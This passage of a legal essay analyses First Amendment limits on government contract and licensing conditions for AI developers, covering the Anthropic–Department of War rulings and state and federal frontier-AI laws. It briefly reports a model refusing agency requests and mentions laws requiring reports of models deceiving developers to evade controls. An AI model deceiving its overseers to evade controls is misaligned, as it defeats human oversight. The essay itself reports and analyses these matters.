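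How much the government's contract terms affect other customers depends on what a separate government version would cost. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year from its model, including $40 million from federal agencies. If it can satisfy the agencies by writing a different system prompt for $1 million a year, it has no reason to change what it sells to everyone else. But if the agencies' terms require a retrained model, and retraining costs $100 million, a separate version would cost more than the agencies pay in a year. The developer must then give up the $40 million or change the model for all its customers. Changing the shared model during the next planned training run might cost very little extra, so many developers would probably do that.

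Critics therefore have a good practical argument, but it is harder to turn into a legal one. The Open Society ruling protects recipients from conditions that control their speech outside the government's programme. The order does not require a developer to change its commercial model, even if doing so would be cheaper. In *Rust*, the Court upheld the family planning rules even though having separate premises cost clinics money. A developer would have a much better case if an agency rejected its government version because the public version was too left-wing.

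Trump's remark to American companies was probably lawful too, because a president may criticise products and urge companies to change them, but he may not back this up with threats. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the association sue a New York official who had allegedly used her power over insurance companies to make them stop doing business with the group. If officials threatened to end a developer's federal contracts unless it removed some opinion from its public chatbot, the developer could rely on *Vullo* as well as *Umbehr*.

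### Is a model's output the developer's speech?

If an agency cancels a contract because of an executive's interview, the contractor's speech is easy to identify, but it is harder to say whose speech a chatbot's answer is, if anyone's.

The developer's best authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media companies could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because they had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a majority, said that a company engages in expression when it chooses which posts to include in a feed, much as a newspaper editor does when choosing articles. She wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to promote "its own vision of ideological balance".

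By this reasoning, a developer also makes expressive choices. It selects training data, writes rules about tone and values, and rewards the model for answers that follow them. Two companies can train on much the same text, and one can produce a model that lectures users about ethics while the other produces one that tells rude jokes, because the companies wanted different products.

An editor can read an article before printing it, but nobody at the developer reads most of a chatbot's answers before users do. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar problem in *Moody*, asking whether a company makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the tool to determine which posts are hateful. The majority did not decide whether feeds are expressive when their algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held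 that whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on the facts about its algorithm.

The mother in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal case in Florida, sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Judge Anne Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, which does not depend on the chatbot or the company having said anything. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court had considered the question.

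xAI challenged a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it compelled them to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The ruling is a good sign for the budget office's memorandum, which also seeks facts about how models work and applies only to companies that want to sell to the government.

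Training choices have a better claim to be speech than individual answers do, because people make them deliberately and often to convey certain values. A slant that a company chose is therefore much more likely to count as its speech than one it never noticed. This creates a difficulty for defenders of the order, who present the word "intentionally" as a limit that protects developers from blame for accidents. If Congress applied the same ban to every model on the market, the word would make the law fairer but also easier to attack under the First Amendment.

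### The website designer and the unwilling customer

Some developers might rely on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) instead. Colorado's antidiscrimination law would have required Lorie Smith, a website designer, to make wedding websites for same-sex couples, which she did not want to do. The Supreme Court ruled for her 6–3 because the websites would have been her own expression, even though customers asked for them. A developer could similarly argue that it helps to create each answer its model gives, and that the government may not force it to create answers it disagrees with.

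The comparison has an obvious weakness. Colorado had agreed in court papers that Smith's designs were original and expressive, and a government arguing with an AI developer would not concede the same. Smith also wrote each site herself, whereas a model may answer millions of questions a day without its developer's involvement.

More importantly, Smith wanted to turn customers away. A developer that dislikes the government's terms can turn the government away by not bidding. *303 Creative* gives the developer no right to make an unwilling customer buy its message. If a city wanted a plain website about bin collections, Smith could not insist on adding her views about marriage.

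For an ordinary purchase, it makes little difference whether a model's output is the developer's speech. An agency can choose the content of speech it buys, as it does when it hires a firm to write a leaflet, and if the output is not speech, the agency can choose it as it would the colour of a carpet. Either way, *Umbehr* still protects what the developer's executives say in public, because they are plainly speaking for themselves.

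Whether a model's output is speech matters much more if a contract requires the seller to keep all its models, including the public one, free of "ideological dogmas". If the output is speech, that term would control what the company says to people who have nothing to do with the government, and *Moody* and the Open Society ruling would both be strong precedents against it. If it is not speech, the term would be closer to a promise to run test Y on every model, and the developer would rely mainly on the vagueness of "dogmas" or the agency's lack of authority from Congress.

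## The two Anthropic rulings: refusing a term or voicing a view

In early 2026 the US Defense Department asked the AI developer Anthropic to accept a contract term, and the company refused. The government then declared Anthropic a risk to national security and told military contractors to stop dealing with it, although the department could have switched suppliers like any other customer. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted because Anthropic refused the term or because the company publicly criticised the government's position.

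### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, in 2024. Anthropic let the department use Claude for some purposes it forbids to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. These limits were purely contractual, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

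The limits caused no trouble for some time. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department asked for a new term allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

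Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei replied in a public statement that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

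On 27 February President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

### A promise, not a belief

The department wanted a contractual promise. Nobody asked Amodei to say that autonomous weapons are safe, and Anthropic could have accepted the term and kept to it while still arguing that they are dangerous.

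The dispute is still relevant to belief attestations because the promise and the belief were hard to separate. Anthropic refused because of its views about AI, and said so. Officials then attacked its views as well as its refusal. Hegseth wrote of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology".

The department's official reasons also resembled Vinson's in *Douds*. In the four-page memorandum that gave those reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic had become a greater risk by insisting on its restrictions and by "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He treated the company's public criticism as one sign that it might interfere with its own software, much as Vinson had let Congress treat a union officer's politics as a sign that he might call a political strike.

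### Two laws on supply chain risk

The department relied on two procurement laws. Congress passed the first, section 3252, after becoming concerned in 2010 that global supply chains left military systems open to attack. The second, section 4713, is part of a 2018 law that also covers other agencies. According to Lawfare, only one use of these powers had been publicly reported before the Anthropic case.

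| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the government may do | Keep the supplier out of the department's national security systems | Bar an agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
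| Where Anthropic challenged it | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review it |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | The department won on 25 September 2026 |

Hegseth's announcement went much further than section 3252 allows. For example, a company that makes army boots would have had to stop using Claude to answer emails from its civilian customers, although those emails have nothing to do with military computers.

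The department formalized both designations on 3 March and told Anthropic the next day. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of supervising military purchases of AI "during an active military conflict".

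### What Judge Lin found

Anthropic brought a retaliation claim in each court. In San Francisco it had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in that response. Even then, the government could win by proving that it *would* have done the same without the speech, not just that it *could* have.

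The government argued that nothing a company says in connection with contract negotiations is protected. Lin disagreed because Anthropic had been discussing the proper limits on the government's use of AI, which she considered a matter of public concern even though a contract was also at stake. She protected what Anthropic said about the two restrictions, in private and in public, but did not hold that the restrictions were themselves speech. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter speech.

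On causation, she relied on the words of the two social media posts, their timing, and a memorandum in which Michael complained that Anthropic had chosen to "publicly spat" with the department. The memorandum is more damaging than the posts, which may be bluster, because it was the only analysis behind the section 3252 designation and gave Anthropic's public statements as a reason for distrust.

The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term without voicing a view. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a danger. Nobody in the record had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

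She also found that accepting the term would not have saved Anthropic. In a court filing, the government had said it feared that the company might secretly alter its models "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". ("DoW" is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.) This point is weaker, because Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February that he would act if Anthropic refused, which suggests that agreeing would have ended the matter. Lawyers wrote the filing months later.

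Lin heard the arguments on 30 July, at a hearing covered in Parloff's (2026) live blog, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. She asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. Counsel would not answer yes or no. That caution hurt the government's case because it suggested officials saw almost no limit on what they could do to a contractor in the name of trust.

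### Contractual power and sovereign power

Lin held that the *Pickering* test, which gives the government more leeway to restrict speech when it acts as an employer or buyer, did not apply, because the measures against Anthropic were an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power".

The government uses contractual power when it ends a contract or declines to award one. Trump had gone further by permanently barring Anthropic from every agency, including those with no part in national security, and Hegseth had done so by interfering in dealings between private companies. Lin also thought that both men wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Making an example of one company is meant to deter others, and a government that tries to control a whole industry's behavior is acting as a ruler rather than a customer. The government's lawyer had conceded that the *Pickering* test does not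 cover actions beyond keeping or ending a contractual relationship.

Her distinction resembles the older one between a privilege and a licence. A contract is a privilege in the old sense, since the department need not buy anything from Anthropic. The ban on contractors' private dealings was closer to refusing a licence, because it forbade transactions that would otherwise have been lawful. It also fails Vinson's baseline test, because Anthropic could still have sold Claude to the boot maker if the military had never bought any AI. The ban took that customer away, much as the 1947 Act took away a non-filing union's freedom to agree to a union shop.

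The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. Lin's injunction prevented that loss. But even if the estimate was several times too high, Anthropic stood to lose much more than the contract whose terms it had refused.

The government-wide bar is harder to classify. Under Vinson's baseline, a company that no agency will buy from has lost only business it was never entitled to. In the part of her ruling on fair procedure, however, Lin wrote that a company has a right to be *considered* for government work like everyone else. She cited an August 2026 decision about Hesai, which the government had listed as a "Chinese military company". This comparison with other bidders is closer to the baseline in *Speiser*, the case about the veterans' tax exemption,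 than to the one in *Douds*.

Lin looked at the role in which the government was acting, while Vinson looked at how much a union lost by not filing. Her approach works well at the extremes, but many measures fall in between, and it has no category for them. A car maker can tell its suppliers not to put a certain battery in its cars, but it has much less reason to care which batteries they put in their own delivery vans. Keeping Claude out of contractors' work for the military is like the rule about cars, although it also controls what other companies use.

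Lin also applied the *Pickering* test, in case it did apply, and reached the same result. She found that the department's interest in national security was serious, but that a hypothetical risk of sabotage could not justify banning Claude at civilian agencies or in companies' private business. She did not order the department to buy Claude, and noted that it is free to choose its AI supplier.

### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed about the cause

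Four weeks later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the exclusion under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Katsas agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, and he thought the exclusion "plainly" counted as an adverse action. But in the passage Reason reprints, he saw "no causal connection" between the advocacy and the exclusion. He held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential.

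Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and throughout 2024 and 2025 the department had only tried to buy more from it. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. The department acted only when the negotiations failed. Katsas conceded that Hegseth's post contained "pungent statements", but he read it as mainly about the refusal, since Hegseth had called Anthropic's behaviour a textbook case of how not to "do business" with the Pentagon.

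This chronology is good evidence that the department did not punish Anthropic for its general views on AI safety. In the final week, however, Amodei refused the term and criticised the department in the same public statement, so the timing of the department's response cannot show which of the two provoked it.

Hegseth's threat of 24 February supports Katsas's view more, because Hegseth made it before that statement and made it depend on whether Anthropic accepted the term. But newspapers had been reporting the dispute since January, and Michael treated the publicity as part of the risk in his memorandum. The department probably had both motives.

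When the government has mixed motives, the outcome can depend on which side has the burden of proof. Lin asked whether speech was a substantial factor and then required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway. Under the test as Katsas stated it, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. If the evidence is evenly balanced on whether the government would have acted anyway, the government loses under Lin's approach and wins under Katsas's.

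### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. The department had to show a risk that someone would "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

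Henderson thought the neighbouring words, such as "sabotage", showed that Congress meant subversive and deceptive acts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse instead reports that she thought Anthropic fell within the definition of a supply chain risk. That appears to be a slip, since it contradicts her argument and would have given her no reason to dissent.

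Henderson thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the First Amendment question. The court split 2–1 on the result, but only the other two judges ruled on free speech.

Her reading of the statute was the stronger one. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making chemical weapons. If every openly stated limit is "manipulation", most commercial models pose a supply chain risk, and the Secretary can choose which developers to exclude. The law also requires him to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the majority required little support for the second finding. It let him make "a clean break" instead of examining each way that contractors use Claude. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on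 a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own statements suggest it had a different kind of threat in mind.

### How far the rulings conflict

The two rulings hardly conflict on the statutes. Lin held that Anthropic was not an "adversary" that might "subvert" a system under section 3252. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that narrower definition, but said they did not control its reading of the broader 2018 law.

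The two courts disagree about why the government acted. The table shows what each court's account implies about things Anthropic might have done differently.

| What Anthropic does | If Katsas is right | If Lin is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts the term and keeps criticising the department | No exclusion | It may still be punished |
| Refuses the term and says nothing in public | Exclusion | The government has not shown that it would have acted |
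| Refuses the term in public, as it did | Exclusion because of the refusal | Punishment because of the criticism |

The first two rows never happened, so the courts had to infer them from the same few weeks of posts, emails and meetings.

Yet both could be right about the measures they reviewed. Katsas was reviewing one exclusion, which covered the department and its contractors' work for it. Refusing a term about military use would naturally explain that exclusion. It does not explain why the boot maker should have to change how it answers emails, or why the federal housing finance regulator should stop using Claude. Those measures make more sense as punishment. A court should therefore consider the cause of each measure separately. Lin considered them together, as the government agreed she should, which let evidence from the most extreme measures count against the narrower one.

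The courts also differed about procedure. Lin held that Anthropic should have been able to respond before the government acted, partly because it could have corrected a basic mistake. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that the department sent its materials on 19 March and considered Anthropic's objections afterwards. On 3 June, Hegseth refused to change his mind.

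For now, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it. Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and to companies like the boot maker.

### A buyer's need for reliable supply

The department had reason to worry about depending on Claude. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic proposed that the department call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two restrictions. A commander would not want to have to make that call during an attack. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January 2026.

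Anthropic had answers to much of this. It helped to fix the disease agency's problem, and Amodei told the department before the designations that the company had no objection to the operation. The department also tests each new version of Claude before using it. But tests cannot find everything, and the department will need new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as the majority put it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

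Rao's point applies to every large language model, because all of them are black boxes. In San Francisco the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier in this respect than its competitors', which left only the government's lack of "trust" in the company. Anthropic does differ from suppliers that accept every lawful use, because it has said it will not support two such uses. But a department can plan around stated limits more easily than hidden ones, and if it finds them unacceptable, it can buy from someone else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

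Lin thought the government's behaviour disproved its stated fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, and on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract to say "we are very close here". Officials later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cybersecurity. These actions are strong evidence that nobody regarded Anthropic as a saboteur, because signing a contract would not make a saboteur safe. They are weaker evidence of retaliation, because a department that mainly wanted the term would also have kept negotiating for it. Lin's reply was that officials were pursuing a deal and a public punishment at the same time.

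A democratic argument also supports the department. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* describes "reverse regulation", in which private firms decide how public institutions may use an important technology. It says such restrictions are generally legal and common, but raises concerns about firms settling basic questions of privacy and national security. Those concerns are a good reason for Congress to pass a law on AI surveillance, but they do little to justify punishing a company for declining to sell, especially when the company's complaint is that existing law is out of date.

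### Using a term to punish a view

Suppose an official dislikes a developer that campaigns for AI regulation. He could write a term he knows the developer will reject, and exclude it once it refuses. Under Katsas's reasoning, he could say that the refusal caused the exclusion.

A court can guard against this by checking whether the agency asks everyone for the same term. The department did fairly well on that test, since Hegseth's instruction of 9 January covered all AI contracts. A court can also compare the penalty with the term. An agency's need for a model it can put to every lawful use is a reason not to buy a restricted one, but not a reason to interfere with the seller's other customers. Frankfurter's requirement in *Douds* that a condition relate to the facility's purpose supports the same distinction.

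Henderson was concerned that whoever replaces Anthropic must agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Ordinarily, a company that refuses a customer's terms loses the sale. If it also risks exclusion from other companies' work for the department, it will accept terms it would otherwise refuse, and may avoid voicing its objections in public.

Neither ruling treats the refusal of a term as speech in itself, which fits the Arkansas boycott ruling, where a refusal to deal was treated as conduct. The government can usually require conduct that people disagree with, and supplying software for all lawful uses is conduct. A developer whose restrictions reflect its values might still argue that giving them up would be a kind of statement. Anthropic told the court that dropping its restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values".

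Katsas's distinction fails if the term is itself a statement of belief. If the department had asked Anthropic to sign "We believe that AI weapons are safe", refusing the term would have been the same act as voicing a view, and the department could not have said that it punished only the refusal. Union officers were in this position under section 9(h), since an officer who would not swear to the belief clause was refusing because of what he believed. A developer that refused to sign a statement of belief could therefore accept everything the D.C. Circuit said about causation and still rely on the Open Society ruling about the AIDS charities.

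### The appeals

On 13 October 2026 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, excused his failure to give notice, and found no retaliatory motive despite the department's own words. CCIA, a technology trade association, also objected to the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), saying that it left contractors less certain of what counts as a supply chain risk.

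The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the full court also has a dissent to consider, on the meaning of a rarely used statute.

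In the San Francisco case, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit. Both sides asked that court to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about why the government acted, and the full D.C. Circuit leaves Katsas's opinion in place, two federal appeals courts will have drawn opposite conclusions from the same events, giving the Supreme Court a stronger reason to take the dispute.

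## Permission to release a model

Under a licensing law, the legislature bans an activity and an agency lifts the ban for applicants who meet certain standards. If Congress required licenses to release AI models, a developer would file evidence about a model and wait for officials to approve the release, refuse it or attach conditions.

The developer cannot release its model while it waits for a licence, so an official who does nothing has in effect refused. The developer also usually has to show that it deserves the licence, whereas in a prosecution the government has to prove its case.

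### Why a belief test is hardest to defend here

Most of the arguments for requiring a statement of belief do not apply when the government issues licences. An agency that lends out a supercomputer can say that the statement helps define the project, and an agency that buys a chatbot can choose its product. An agency that issues release permits only lifts a ban that the government itself imposed, without funding or buying anything.

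There is no dispute about baselines here either. If the government had never acted, the developer could have released its model, so a refusal leaves it worse off even by Vinson's test in *Douds*. The developer also can't get the permit from anyone else. And if only companies that sign can release models, every company in the market will have professed the same opinion, and the public will not know how many of them believe it.

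The best argument for asking about beliefs is that the government licenses dangerous activities, and people's attitudes affect how safely they work. In 2011, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a policy statement on "safety culture" that covers the values of the companies it licenses as well as their behaviour. But the statement sets out expectations, not binding rules. An inspector can also learn about a plant's safety culture from conduct, such as how managers treat a worker who reports a fault. And a developer who thinks talk of human extinction is silly might still run a careful laboratory.

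### Two applicants who would not answer

In 1971 the Supreme Court decided three cases about admission to the bar, the licence that lawyers need to practise. It split five to four each time, with Potter Stewart in the majority.

Sara Baird had graduated from Stanford's law school and passed Arizona's written bar exam. When the state bar asked her to list every organisation she had joined since she was 16, she named her church choir, the Girl Scouts, the Young Republicans and the Young Democrats, among others. But she would not say whether she had ever belonged to the Communist Party or any organisation that advocated the violent overthrow of the government, so the bar committee stopped processing her application.

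Baird won at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Baird v. State Bar of Arizona*. Hugo Black, who had dissented in *Douds*, wrote the plurality opinion for four justices. He said practising law is "not a matter of grace, but of right" for someone with the necessary learning and character, and that a state may not ask about a person's views solely to withhold a right or benefit because of them. He also pointed out that a false answer was perjury, so Arizona was in effect asking Baird to guess what every group she had ever joined advocated.

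Stewart cast the deciding vote on narrower grounds. The question covered people who had joined a group without knowing its aims, and the committee had admitted that it would reject an applicant who currently thought violent overthrow was "something to be sought after". Stewart wrote that a state may not act against anyone "merely because of his beliefs".

Five justices therefore agreed that a state may not refuse a licence because of a belief alone, although no single opinion had five votes. The committee was looking for much the same belief that the *Douds* affidavit covered under Vinson's narrow reading, but the Court still rejected Arizona's question.

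The dissenters mostly disagreed with the majority about the question's purpose. Byron White thought a state could reject a lawyer who believed in violence and intended to act on that belief in advising clients, and could ask preliminary questions to find out. John Marshall Harlan accepted that states could not exclude people for "theoretical beliefs in the 'right' of revolution".

Martin Stolar, whose case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *In re Stolar*, was already a lawyer in New York when he applied to join the Ohio bar. Ohio asked him to list every club, society or organisation he had ever belonged to. He refused, though he had given Ohio his answers to New York's questions, nine character references and his criminal record, which consisted of two speeding convictions. One of his two investigators found him "honest and forthright" and was willing to recommend him, but Ohio would not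 let him take the bar examination.

Black wrote that law students who know they will have to list their organisations will avoid unpopular ones. Ohio's committee had said it would investigate further if it thought a listed group had "espoused illegal aims". A release permit that required a company to list its researchers' memberships would have a similar effect. Depending on who ran the agency, researchers might avoid groups that want to pause AI development or groups that oppose regulating it.

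### New York's requirement of belief

New York had asked Stolar whether he believed in "the principles underlying the form of government of the United States", and he had answered yes. The state required every applicant to provide "satisfactory proof" that they believed in that form of government and were loyal to it. Groups of law students challenged this rule and lost in *Law Students Civil Rights Research Council v. Wadmond*.

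Stewart, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, said that if the Court had only the words of the rule to consider, this "would be a different case". The Court upheld the rule because New York's officials had read it extremely narrowly. On their reading, applicants did not have to prove anything, and the "form of government" meant the Constitution. "Belief" and "loyalty" meant only that an applicant was willing to swear to support the Constitution and could do so in good faith.

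New York had revised its questionnaire during the lawsuit, and the new version fitted this reading. It asked applicants about membership only in groups they knew were advocating overthrowing the government, and about whether they had intended to further that aim. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Law Students Civil Rights Research Council v. Wadmond*, the questionnaire also asked whether applicants could affirm loyalty to the Constitution "without any mental reservation". Applicants with a reservation could explain it and might still be admitted. The challengers could not name anyone New York had unjustifiably refused.

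The Court had in effect turned a statement of belief into a promise, as it did with the Massachusetts oath a year later. This protected applicants who knew about the narrow reading, but a student who read only the rule would still have thought that New York licensed people based on their beliefs.

An agency that licenses AI models may therefore ask what a developer has done and plans to do, whether it will obey the rules, and what its model can do. If a company says it will not report incidents because it thinks reporting is pointless, the agency can refuse the permit because of that plan, but it cannot refuse a company that holds the same belief and will report anyway. An applicant takes a greater risk by refusing to answer a relevant question. In *Konigsberg v. State Bar* (1961), the Court let California reject a bar applicant who would not say whether he had been a Communist, and it did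 not overrule that decision in 1971.

### When releasing a model is publishing

Releasing a model can also be a form of publishing, especially if the developer lets anyone download its weights. The First Amendment makes it much harder for the government to license publication than to license a trade. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a board whose approval cinemas needed before showing a film, the Supreme Court held that the censor must act quickly and itself go to court to prove that a film is unprotected.

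The closest precedent for software is a case that the courts never resolved. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption programs as weapons, so the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish his source code online. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled in 1999 that this was an unlawful restraint on speech. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. Model weights are also harder to defend as speech than source code, because the panel had stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and nobody learns much by reading billions of numbers.

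### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful models. None of these laws requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.

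The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In California and New York, the harm must come from a "single incident", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Most reportable incidents involve actual harm, but developers must also report some cases in which a model deceives them to evade their controls.

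A developer does not have to sign a statement of belief to release a model in California. The framework required by SB 53 is closer to a commitment attestation, except that the developer writes the promises itself. Breaking them can cost up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that sincerely thinks the danger is remote can say so, although a hostile attorney general might argue that its view was unreasonable.

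New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the state has already opened a register for them. Registering identifies a company but does not commit it to any view of AI.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor's report is partly an opinion, since it involves professional judgement, but the opinion is the auditor's and the developer can publicly disagree with it.

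### The federal bills of late 2026

In 2023 OpenAI openly supported licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but state lawmakers later settled on published safety frameworks instead. Two senators introduced a bill in 2025 that would have required government testing before a model reached the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

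The clearest licensing proposal is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it a "full-on licensing regime" because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. One of them, Celeste Maloy, said companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block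 a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The draft would also let the government make a developer specify limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, and keep to them. This is the most far-reaching commitment in any of these bills, and it would restrict a company's research much more than a signed opinion would. But it is easier to defend under the oath cases, because a developer could obey the limits while campaigning to abolish them.

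The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, but it would still let the government block dangerous models. Under the July version, if the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order against a model, the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Given his opinion in *Speiser*, Brennan might have approved of putting the burden of proof on the government.

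The July version would also have licensed outside verifiers to judge developers' safety frameworks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Officials could impose a belief test through these licenses, without any developer signing anything, by licensing only verifiers who shared their view of extinction risk. People with one opinion would then judge every framework. A verifier rejected for its views could rely on *Baird*.

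The table shows what each measure makes a developer do before or after release.

| Law or bill | Does release need permission? | What the developer has to say or promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | No | Promises in its own framework, facts about incidents, and risk assessments that mix fact and judgement |
| New York RAISE Act | No approval of models, but large developers register | Its own framework, and facts about incidents within 72 hours |
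| Illinois SB 315 | No | Much the same, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Yes | Evidence for independent evaluations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Models must meet federal standards, and the government can block them | A safety framework, facts about incidents, and possibly promised limits on capabilities |
| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | No, but the government can block dangerous models | Evidence for independent evaluations |

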